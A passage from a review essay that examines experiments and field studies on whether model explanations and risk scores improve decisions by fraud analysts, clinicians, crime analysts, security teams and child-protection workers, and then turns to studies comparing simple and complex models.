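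### Why the conclusions differ

The first experiment seemed to show that the score does harm and explanations make up for it. The second seemed to show that the score helps and explanations add nothing. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the design changes. They describe the accuracy gain in the first experiment as statistically significant, but the original paper says it was not, so the first result was weaker than their account implies.

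The fraud rate is the most obvious possible explanation. Analysts who expect most payments to be legitimate may judge badly when half are fraudulent. Being more willing to approve payments in general also raises accuracy only when most of them are legitimate.

Still, the different mix of payments alone can't explain the reversal. Applying the first experiment's error rates to a batch with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of about 77% with the record alone, 72% with the score and 78–80% with attributions. The score would still look harmful and the attributions helpful. So the analysts must have made different decisions in the second experiment, whether because they expected less fraud or had more practice, or by chance.

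Chance may account for much of the apparent benefit of attributions. The 51.0% accuracy with the score alone came from 200 payments, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true figure could be several points higher and the benefit much smaller. The second experiment had two and a half times as many payments in the score-only condition.

The other changes seem less important. Attributions did not improve accuracy in the second experiment either, so the switch to a monetary measure does not explain why they showed no benefit, although it did change the conclusion about the score. The option to escalate probably had a limited effect, because analysts used it for only 1–6% of payments.

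Both experiments had only three analysts, who were all the fraud analysts at the partner organisation, and the results may not hold for a larger or less experienced team. The stages also came in a fixed order, so some of the improvement between the first and second could be due to practice. Practice can't easily explain why analysts slowed down when the attributions appeared, but they had little time to get used to each kind of explanation and got no feedback on their decisions. In their normal work they regularly hear which cases they got wrong, and might learn from this when an attribution deserves attention.

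### More confidence without better decisions

After each decision in the second experiment, the analysts rated their confidence and the quality of the information. They gave the top confidence rating to 12% of decisions with the record alone and 24% with the score. When attributions were added, this rose to 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increase over the score without attributions was significant for TreeInterpreter and LIME. The analysts also rated information quality highest with LIME, although losses were highest with it.

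The analysts were about as confident with the placebos as with the score alone. They rated the information as worse with placebos than with no explanation, even though they still had the record and score. Because the placebos came last, practice alone can't account for the higher confidence with real attributions. The analysts could evidently tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but this did not lead to better decisions about fraud.

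A larger follow-up involving Feedzai researchers avoids some of these weaknesses. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from real payments and four public datasets, including ones on credit and health risks. Each participant reviewed cases in several conditions in random order, including one with a score and no explanation. The other conditions each used one of eight versions of SHAP, which differ mainly in the reference point they compare a case with.

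None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy. The estimates ranged from a 24% fall in the odds of a correct decision to a 19% rise, and they were uncertain enough that a modest effect in either direction is possible. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half. One version left confidence almost unchanged, so the claim in the paper's summary that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong.

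The researchers warn that this extra confidence could make people rely too much on the model. The worry is reasonable, but they did not report how often people accepted wrong scores with and without explanations. Participants were much less likely to be right when the model's score was far from the truth, perhaps because they followed the score or because the same cases were hard for both them and the model.

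The follow-up also found that people were less confident when an attribution was more concentrated on a few features, even though designers often assume that people prefer such attributions because there is less to take in. Standard technical measures of faithfulness to the model did not predict higher confidence or clearer explanations. A company therefore can't use technical measures alone to decide how much explanation to give.

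### What the analysts wanted instead

In interviews after the second experiment, the three analysts said that attributions could point them to parts of the record worth a closer look, but they used the attributions very differently. One stopped reading them when they did not make sense, which made the work faster. Another read them carefully and checked them against the record, expecting to speed up after gaining some trust in them. Some of this checking may have been more thorough than analysts would manage at work, so attributions may slow them down less there than in the experiment.

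They had several suggestions:

- Make each reason easy to check against the rest of the record.
- Show whether it matches the way the analyst or the team has decided similar cases.
- Show how often the same explanation has been right before.
- Put the important facts on one screen, so that analysts don't have to scroll.

Only some of these suggestions concern the model. The last is a request for a better display of the evidence, which a shop could provide without explaining the score. None of the suggestions has been tested in a comparable way, and people's preferences were a poor guide to performance in this experiment.

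*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), by two of the same researchers, similarly argues that developers should give people information suited to the task instead of relying on general-purpose explanations. Its example is matching scientific papers with reviewers. Highlighting similar passages in a paper and a reviewer's profile led to better matches than showing the model's score alone, while standard explanations made decisions worse. The participants were stand-ins for the scientists who normally do this job, so the result is only suggestive for professionals.

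Chen and Talwalkar also describe a test that researchers can run before taking up analysts' time. They train a program to detect fraud from the same information an analyst would see, with or without the explanation, and check whether the explanation makes the program more accurate. When they tried this with Feedzai, the results agreed with those from the human analysts. The test can show that an explanation contains little useful information, but it can't show how a person will react to the explanation.

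Written explanations may suit analysts better than lists of features, though the evidence so far is weak. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts. Three full-time analysts used it at work for a month, with a language model explaining briefly why the system had flagged each customer. The analysts said the explanations made sorting alerts less tiring and drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor. They also found alerts useful for customers who had not yet moved much money, because they could watch those customers for a few weeks.

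This is closer to investigating, because the written account suggests what to look for next. The share of alerts worth pursuing rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, but that measures how well the new system picks customers to flag. The trial had no group that saw the same alerts without the written account, so it can't show what the explanations contributed.

### When attributions change what people notice

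An older experiment suggests that attributions can influence people's reasoning without improving their answers. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked students, not professionals, to judge whether a model's alerts were correct, with no further investigation. In the first part, 102 students judged predictions that someone had a high income. They were right 59% of the time with the score and 61% after also seeing SHAP values, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of five points or more.

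In the second part, 57 people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about school pupils' mathematics results and explained each answer. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, but in some cases it changed the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 participants who saw no SHAP values mentioned absences from school, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw them. Weerts and colleagues found no case where SHAP values made people overlook something they would otherwise have considered. However, participants had all the information on screen, whereas an investigator who overlooks a fact might also miss new evidence it would have led to.

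### Insulin doses with good and faulty explanations

Clinicians who set a treatment have to decide what to do for the patient, so their work is closer to investigating a case. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested attributions with eight clinicians in China. Each chose insulin doses for 40 patient records, first alone, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with both the recommendation and an explanation. The explanation could list pairs of facts as well as single ones, because the effect of a blood glucose reading may depend on an earlier dose.

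| What the clinicians saw | Average distance from the experts' dose | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Record and recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Record, recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

He and colleagues conclude that the recommended dose did little by itself and that explanations may be indispensable in some settings. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The recommended dose reduced the average error by 0.13 units, and the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12. Only the combined reduction was significant, so the study doesn't show which mattered more.

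The improvement was significant for the four junior clinicians but not for the four senior ones. This fits the idea that explanations help most when people know enough to recognise a good answer but would struggle to produce it. But everyone completed the stages in the same order, at least a week apart, and saw the same patients each time, so practice may account for part of the gain. The study measured agreement with an expert panel, not the effect on patients' blood glucose.

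The researchers then shuffled the explanations for ten cases without telling the clinicians, so that facts appeared with the wrong contributions. The benefit shrank or reversed, most of all for junior clinicians. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so it is unclear how much the doses themselves got worse.

The faulty explanations here were quite different from the placebos in the fraud experiment, which did about as well as real attributions. That difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A fraud analyst can ignore the number of cents in a price, but a wrong contribution attached to a glucose reading looks as if it might matter. Bad explanations may do the most harm when they use the right facts and the reader lacks the experience to spot the error.

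He and colleagues worked with experienced doctors to build medical rules into the method that produced the real explanations, for example to stop it from treating a rise in blood glucose as a reason for less insulin. Experts then judged 74.3% of the listed items fully correct, up from 52.5%. However, the rules changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. If the model did cut a dose because glucose had risen, the corrected explanation might hide that mistake from a validator. This would matter less to a clinician who uses the list only as a reminder of what to consider.

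### Treatment advice that clinicians accept in part

Treatment decisions in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are harder to score because doctors often disagree about the best treatment. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to decide whether to change the fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) given to four patients from real hospital records. The clinicians treated the first patient without the model. For the second they saw its recommendation, for the third they also saw a SHAP chart, and for the fourth they saw a ranked list of alternative treatments.

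Clinicians rated the advice as more useful with the SHAP chart than without it, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. They also said it increased their confidence more. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with or without the chart, compared with 33% for clinicians who had not seen the advice. The researchers had picked cases where the model departed from common practice, and nobody knows which treatment was best, so the study can't show whether the clinicians should have followed the model more or less often.

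The chart may also have left out the step that mattered to clinicians. The model sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the treatment with the best estimated chance of survival for each group. The SHAP chart showed why a patient belonged to a group, but not why that group should get a particular treatment. One clinician could not see why a low reading on a blood test was a reason to give fluids, and rejected the advice.

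Sivaraman and colleagues learned more from recordings of the clinicians thinking aloud. Seven ignored the model, three either followed it completely or overruled it, and two always accepted at least part of its advice. The other twelve negotiated, for example by taking the advice on fluids but not on drugs, or by agreeing with a treatment but delaying it. They found the recommendations more useful than the other clinicians did. A count of accepted and rejected answers would miss most of this, which is one reason results from validating a model's outputs apply poorly to treatment decisions.

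The list of alternatives seemed to suit this way of working better than the SHAP chart, because it let clinicians compare options. It showed five treatments, the model's rating of each, and how often doctors had used each one for similar patients. Some clinicians found this reassuring, while others worried that it would teach novices to copy common mistakes. Clinicians rated cases as harder with the list than without any AI, possibly because they considered more possibilities or just had more to read.

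Several clinicians said their trust would depend mainly on evidence that the model improves patients' outcomes, ideally from a randomised trial. Eleven of the 24 also wanted information found in neither the record nor the model. One said that if the AI's recommendation about fluids differed from their own, the next step would be to "walk into the room, do a leg raise, do a ultrasound". Briefly raising a patient's legs shows whether more fluid is likely to help. Feature attributions can't supply that result, but a surprising recommendation can be a good reason to do the test.

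## Investigators using models at work

An intensive-care doctor who doubts a model's advice can examine the patient. Other investigators can also look beyond the model's output, for example by searching another database or reading an old case file. To see how investigators do this, researchers have watched crime analysts and child-protection workers use models, and have worked shifts in a computer security team. Most of these studies recorded what investigators did and what they said they wanted. Few checked whether investigators made better decisions, and the strongest of those gave them a score with no explanation.

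### Linking crimes at the National Crime Agency

Analysts in a unit of the UK's National Crime Agency try to identify serious sexual offences committed by the same person. Offenders often leave no physical evidence, so the analysts compare how the offenders behaved. They start from one crime, called the index offence, and search a database of about 37,000 cases for others that resemble it in distinctive ways.

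Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, tested a tool that ranks past crimes by the estimated probability that the same offender committed them. Beside each crime, five cells show how much each feature contributed to that probability, with stronger colours for larger contributions. The features are similarity of method, distance between the crimes, time between them, difference in time of day and difference in the victims' ages.

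Analysts can also open a table with a row for each crime and a column for each recorded behaviour, sometimes more than a hundred. A coloured cell means the offender behaved in that way. The table doesn't use the model's predictions. Analysts already made such tables by hand, and the tool just fills them in faster.

Six analysts volunteered to use the tool on three real series of crimes. Two missed the third series, which left 16 sessions. In each session, the tool showed the 20 highest-ranked crimes. At least one was known to belong with the index offence, but the analysts and the researchers in the room were unaware of this. An eye tracker recorded where the analysts looked, and the software logged each time they opened the table of behaviours.

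Analysts looked most at each crime's reference number, which they needed to find the crime in their other databases. They looked next most at distance and similarity of method, and much less at the other three features. Partway down the list they stopped looking at the probabilities, but they went on checking distance and method for lower-ranked crimes. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that the tool shows analysts the factors that matter to their decisions. That may be right, but distance and method are also the features analysts know best and the ones that usually contribute most to the score, so they would tend to have the strongest colours. Eye tracking can't show whether analysts looked at these features because they mattered to the decision, because they were familiar or because of their colour. It also can't show whether looking at them changed a decision.

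The analysts opened the table of behaviours 279 times, 260 of them to compare a single crime with the index offence. They seem to have taken candidates from the model's list and checked them one at a time against evidence they already knew how to read. Their use of the table varied a lot. In 12 of the 16 sessions the analyst opened it at least ten times, but one analyst opened it only six times in three sessions.

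Woodhams and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They knew that each list contained a linked crime, but they don't report how often analysts found it. No group saw the ranking without the five features. In surveys, the analysts said the tool was easy to use but disagreed about whether it made them more productive.

The tool had another chart comparing crimes on the same five features, but a fault made its data wrong. Participants noticed, which is some evidence that they were paying attention. The researchers had to discard the results for that chart.

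### A security team and its AI assistant

A security operations centre monitors an organisation's computers for break-ins. Its software raises alerts, most of which are false alarms. For each alert, an analyst has to find out which device was involved, who owns it and what it was doing, then close the case (or "ticket") with a short report.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the security centre of a large university. Two of the researchers took jobs there as analysts and helped build an agent called the Companion. An agent here means a language model that chooses what to search, reads the results and continues until it can draft a report. The Companion can look things up but can't change anything in the centre's systems.

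For the last four months, some of the more experienced analysts could choose to use the Companion. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts used some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), agreed with its verdict on 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%).

The figure for recommendations is flattering. When the Companion called an alert benign it recommended no action, so there was nothing to delete.

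| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst deleted the recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Malicious | 30 | 10 (33%) |

Analysts deleted the Companion's recommendation on almost half of the 70 tickets where it did not classify the alert as benign. When they deleted it, they usually kept the rest of the draft.

The analysts often had information that the Companion lacked. Of the 40 alerts it labelled uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those were the same kind of alert, about a service that lets people reach a private computer over the internet. Each alert looked odd on its own, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set up such connections. A fuller explanation of the Companion's reasoning would not have given them this information.

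However, nobody established who was right. The analysts had read the draft before reaching their own verdict, and the researchers did not have independent experts review the tickets. Analysts changed recommendations only by removing an action. This will usually be correct if most alerts are false alarms, but the same pattern would appear if busy analysts were closing tickets too readily.

#### Why the screenshots mattered

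At first the Companion reported its search results as text. The results were correct, but analysts were unwilling to rely on them, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. In more than four weeks they used the Companion on only three of the tickets in the study. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, as analysts did in their own reports. Use began to rise, and over the last four weeks the analysts used it on almost half of the centre's tickets. They kept at least some of its screenshots on 95 of the remaining 105 tickets.

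A language model can write a convincing result for a search it never ran. A separate program took these screenshots from the source's own page, so the model could not have faked them. Analysts could therefore confirm a claim quickly by looking at a screenshot instead of repeating the search.

But the screenshots also saved the analysts from having to take their own, so the study can't separate the effect of greater trust from that of convenience. Three tickets are also a poor baseline, and the analysts were getting used to the tool over the same period.

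The Companion's instructions also seem to have mattered. Analysts could rewrite them to change the order of the investigation or the layout of the report. On a measure of how much of the draft's wording reached the final report, the median was 98.2% with analyst-written instructions and 69.8% with the original ones. Completely rewritten reports still scored about 50% because they described the same incident. The analysts who wrote their own instructions may have been the most enthusiastic users, which may explain some of the difference.

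A screenshot shows what a search returned, but not whether the result is relevant. One alert contained a link to a known piece of malware as background information. The Companion looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the computer under investigation. The analyst still closed the ticket as benign, but a genuine screenshot of the search would have made the mistake more convincing. On another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it had come from.

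#### Did it save time?

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30–50% of their time per ticket. They compared the recorded times with the analysts' own estimates of how long a ticket usually took by hand, which nobody had timed, and also asked the analysts how much time they thought they had saved.

| Analyst | Estimated time by hand | Median time with Companion | Analyst's estimate of the saving |
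|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10–20 minutes | 9.9 minutes | About half |
| A3 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new problem | 7.6 minutes | About 40% |
| A5 | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 20.6 minutes | 10 minutes per ticket |

The figures for A5 are inconsistent, because the Companion can't have saved ten minutes on a routine ticket that took this analyst about eight minutes by hand. All three analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked ones it could handle quickly. But the recorded times include interruptions, which make the Companion look slower than it was. I think it probably saved A2 and A3 some time, but the study doesn't support a precise figure.

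A small laboratory test did measure accuracy on similar work. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to examine for each alert and shows SHAP evidence for and against each possible type of attack, without recommending an answer. With its help, 13 people classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time. This is encouraging for giving investigators suggestions about what to examine instead of an answer. But the participants were not security analysts, and the assistant had learned what to suggest from simulated analysts, so the result may not hold for a working team.

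### Child-protection workers with an unexplained score

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year. Workers have a few minutes to read each report, look up the family's history and decide whether to send someone to investigate. Some agencies also give them a risk score from 1 to 20. In the trial below, the score reflected the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The score doesn't assess the new report itself, so the workers are investigating more than checking the model's output, although they don't visit the family themselves.

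*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested such a score in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. A team of about five workers discussed each report. The workers could see the score for a random half of families and worked as usual for the rest. They knew what kind of information went into the score but were not told why a particular child's score was high or low.

Access to the score seems to have reduced harm to children. Grimon and Mills combined six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though this fall was not statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six types of visit in advance but not how to combine them, so the evidence is good but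 not overwhelming.

Teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, rather than by following the score. They investigated about the same share of families with or without it, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. Among the highest-scoring children whom teams decided not to investigate, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it (p = 0.07). Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not.

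Grimon and Mills examined the teams' notes to find out why the score helped. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used words such as "new" and "prior" that distinguish current events from history. The score summarised only the family's past, so it may have freed workers to think about what had changed. It helped mainly in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

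This study is the best evidence that a model can help investigators at work. No group of workers received feature attributions, so it doesn't show whether attributions would have helped further. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to think about the family's history. Showing random scores to another group would have tested this, as placebo explanations do for attributions, but it would be hard to justify when children's safety is at stake.

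#### When the score was wrong

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania provides a rare chance to see how workers respond to faulty scores. Its tool also gave a score from 1 to 20 without explaining it. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. After the tool launched in 2016, the county discovered that a technical fault had caused some inputs to be miscalculated, often as zeros where there should have been a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

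The workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

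These workers may not have realised that anything was wrong with the tool. They had heard the call and could still see the correct records, so their decisions would have partly followed the correct score even if they had ignored the displayed one. But they did not ignore it completely. Among cases that should have had the flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

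De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or harmed. If a list had shown no previous reports for a family with a long history, someone might have found the fault, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped reading the records. The crime analysts who spotted the faulty chart give some support to the first possibility. The nurse-scheduling experiment, where explanations drew people's eyes away from the shift plan, supports the second.

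In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but noticed extreme ones. If this is typical, an explanation attached to every case would often go unread.

### What screeners asked for and what they used

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a year of work with 19 child-protection screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score. The screeners first discussed some past cases with the score but no explanation of it. They tended to set the score aside when it differed from their view, and one team wished it knew how the tool had reached the score.

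When the researchers asked what else would help, the screeners were sure they wanted to know why the model had made each prediction. They were interested in how much each factor mattered, what steps the model took and how the score would change if the facts were different. Some also wanted to see similar past cases. But after seeing a design for showing these cases, screeners worried that it would encourage biased decisions, and the researchers left it out of the formal test.

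In that test, 13 screeners used four displays while making 73 decisions between them. After each decision, they said which displays had helped.

| Display | Share of decisions where screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|
| How much each factor raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% |
| What past children with a given score were like | 20.5% |
| How the score would change if the facts were different | 16.4% |
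| Which factors matter most to the model overall | 0% |

The screeners clearly preferred the feature attribution display, but it was also the one that opened by default. They had asked for a display that answered what-if questions, then found it helpful in only about one decision in six. Zytek and colleagues suggest that people working this quickly seldom have a particular what-if question in mind. The screeners had also worried that this display might look like advice about what to change in the child's life, which the model couldn't give because it had no information about causes.

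The researchers did not measure whether any of the displays improved decisions. They paired real descriptions of suspected abuse with artificial data about the families, so there were no true outcomes to compare the screeners' decisions with. The screeners' most common reason for trusting a prediction was that it matched their own view. An attribution that people find helpful because it matches their view may make them more confident without giving them new information, as seems to have happened with the fraud analysts.

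Most of the changes screeners requested concerned the case rather than the model. They wanted to see "risk factors" and "protective factors", the terms they already used, and only the important ones. One was puzzled that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a child's score. The model was a linear formula with 461 inputs, but someone who could read all of it would still wonder why a missing date of birth should protect a child. Zytek and colleagues conclude that for these users, understandable inputs may matter more than a simple calculation.

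Workers can also understand a factor and still consider it irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes an Allegheny worker who thought a prison sentence from ten years ago had nothing to do with a child's situation today. An attribution that listed the prison sentence would be a poor lead, but it could show the worker why the score was high and give them a reason to discount it. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes interviews that found a wider mismatch. Allegheny's workers were thinking about the child's immediate safety, while the tool predicted much later events as proxies for risk.

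The Colorado trial suggests that such a mismatch isn't always a weakness, though the workers' objection is reasonable. Grimon and Mills think it may have helped that the score covered only family history, while workers assessed the current report themselves. If workers know exactly what a score leaves out, they know what they still have to judge. They can learn this once from a short description of the model, without a new explanation for every case.

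There is even less evidence on what workers would do with a redesigned tool. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues used design ideas for new interfaces to explore the difficulties social workers have with these tools. The title suggests that the Colorado screeners were not alone in their doubts about similar cases. Studies like this can identify workers' objections before anyone builds the tool, but reactions to a design only show what workers say they prefer.

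#### Requests for reasons, use of evidence

The crime analysts and the security analysts also asked for explanations, but their behaviour suggests they wanted evidence at least as much. In early workshops, the crime analysts asked to see how the tool made its predictions. When they used it, they looked most at the reference number that led to the full record, and most of them repeatedly opened the table of behaviours.

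One analyst in the security centre said they would need to see how the Companion had reached its conclusion to trust it more, although the interface already displayed each search and each step of its reasoning. In follow-up messages to the Companion, analysts asked for raw evidence on six tickets and for an explanation on only one. The largest rise in use came just after screenshots were attached, and these didn't show how the model reasoned. The fraud analysts similarly asked for reasons they could easily check against the record.

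Investigators may still have a use for the model's reasons. The five coloured cells in the crime tool may have helped analysts decide which crimes to look up, and a security analyst who can already see every step has little need to ask for an explanation. But when investigators ask why a model gave an answer, they may often want to know what in the case should worry them. A feature attribution answers that question only if the model's reasons are also good reasons to worry.

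### The missing comparison

None of the crime-linkage, security-centre and child-protection studies measured the effect of adding an explanation to the model's output. The crime analysts all saw the five features, and the security analysts all got a full draft report. The Colorado trial compared a score with no score. Zytek and colleagues showed screeners the score first and the explanations later, but used different cases each time and never measured the quality of decisions.

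The Colorado trial would be a good model for a better study. Researchers could randomly assign families to no score, a score, or a score with a short list of reasons, then use hospital records to measure harm. The study would need many children, because detecting a benefit half as large takes about four times as many. If adding reasons brought half as much benefit as the score did, comparing the score with and without reasons would take nearly 19,000 children to be as reliable as the original trial. A security centre could run a cheaper test by giving analysts past alerts with known answers and randomly leaving out parts of the draft report.

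Such a test should also include people who would not choose to use the tool. The six crime analysts were volunteers, and three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets in the security study. Volunteers probably like these tools more than their colleagues do. They may also be better at spotting mistakes, especially in the security centre, where managers gave only experienced analysts access for that reason. A new recruit who has to use the Companion might accept the recommendations that these analysts deleted.

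The Colorado trial largely avoids this problem. Workers could choose whether to look at the score, but Grimon and Mills compared all families whose score was available with all those whose score was not, even if no one looked. They therefore measured the effect of offering the tool to an agency's ordinary staff.

Working conditions would still limit how far any one result applies. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that time pressure, scarce resources and organisational demands strongly affect how workers make these decisions. The Colorado screeners spent five to ten minutes on each case, while some crime analysts spent two hours on one series. An explanation that takes a minute to read would take up 10 to 20% of the screeners' time on a case, but less than 1% of those analysts' time on a series.

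## Experiments comparing simple and complex models

Using a model with few inputs keeps the explanation short. The Colorado screeners had a linear formula with 461 inputs, too many for anyone to take in during a ten-minute review, but a formula with two inputs fits on one line. Advocates of simple models expect people who can read the whole calculation to know when to follow it and when to overrule it. The experiments described so far can't test this because they mostly kept the model fixed and changed the explanation.

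One problem with comparing simple and complex models is that the complex model may be more accurate, so people may do better with it for reasons unrelated to its readability.

### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear formula's predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions and the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and distance to the subway.

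The researchers varied whether the model used all eight facts or only two, bathrooms and floor area, and whether the screen showed the formula. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The two- and eight-feature versions were about equally accurate, and with one exception the researchers chose apartments for which both gave the same prediction after rounding. Differences between the groups therefore had to come from how the model looked. Even the "complex" model was a linear formula, so these experiments don't show how people would do with a neural network or with an explanation computed after the fact.

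In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices. They then saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Another group did the task without a model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula, though the researchers had not planned that last comparison.

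Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. People with the visible two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they strayed from its predictions about as far as people with the hidden eight-feature model.

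The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake by the model. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than one of the same size with a single bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price for this apartment than people who couldn't. For the other apartment, which had two bathrooms, showing the formula made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's. But an unplanned analysis found that seeing the formula left their estimates further from the real price.

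| Experiment | What changed | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | Original design | Best with two-feature formula | No significant difference | Worse with formula shown |
| 2 (750) | Prices cut to a tenth | Best with two-feature formula | No significant difference | Worse with formula shown |
| 3 (1,000) | Own estimate before seeing any model | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
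| 4 (800) | No guessing of the model; half warned of odd apartments | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with formula shown, unless warned |

The results for large mistakes come from the three-bathroom apartment and, in the fourth experiment, an even more unusual apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

The third experiment also measured following in a second way, called weight of advice. If *u*₁ is someone's first estimate, *m* the model's prediction and *u*₂ the final estimate, it is

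|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. This measure distinguishes a person who moved towards the model from one who agreed with it all along. It also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature model.

### Why the formula made mistakes harder to notice

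Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its inflated price for an oddly laid-out apartment. With a screen full of weights to look at, they may have overlooked the apartment's odd features. Participants may also have been anchored by their own guess of the model's prediction, which was still on the screen when they gave their final estimate. People who could see the formula guessed the inflated price fairly accurately. Those who couldn't see it assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, which pulled their final estimates in the right direction.

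The later experiments help separate the two explanations. In the third, everyone estimated all twelve prices before learning there was a model, and showing the formula no longer did any harm. That fits both explanations, because people had looked at the apartment first and were now anchored on their own estimate. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but people who saw the formula still corrected less, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the effect.

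Half the participants in the fourth experiment also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message moved people further from the model's price, and with it, showing the formula no longer did significant harm. For the three-bathroom apartment used in the earlier experiments, the harm disappeared (p = 0.996). For the smaller apartment, people shown the formula still did worse, though not significantly (p = 0.10), so the message may not have removed all of the harm.

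This is consistent with information overload, but none of the experiments measured where people looked. Seeing the calculation may also have persuaded them. The researchers had recognised before the first experiment that people might follow a model more if they understood how it reached its answer. Someone who sees three bathrooms multiplied by $350,000 can confirm that the arithmetic is right and forget to ask whether a third bathroom is worth that much in a one-bedroom apartment. A warning would help with this too.

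Each remedy has a drawback outside the laboratory. The researchers showed the warning only on apartments they had chosen because the model was badly wrong about them. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but it would also flag cases where the main model is right, and some reviewers would then override good answers.

Asking for the reviewer's own estimate first takes extra time, and it may work less well as reviewers get used to the model. In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated the price of each apartment in turn before seeing the model's prediction for it. People who could see the model's two-feature formula soon made first estimates that were closer to the predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned the model's weights and begun pricing apartments as it did. This could help someone who has to work without the model, but it makes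 a reviewer a less independent check on it.

### Teachers and property workers

Real simple and complex models differ in more than what appears on the screen. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained several of each kind and compared their accuracy and how well people understood them. They used two public datasets. In one, the models predict which Portuguese pupils will fail their final year, so that a school can offer extra tutoring to a quarter of the pupils. In the other, they predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can choose which quarter of the houses to inspect.

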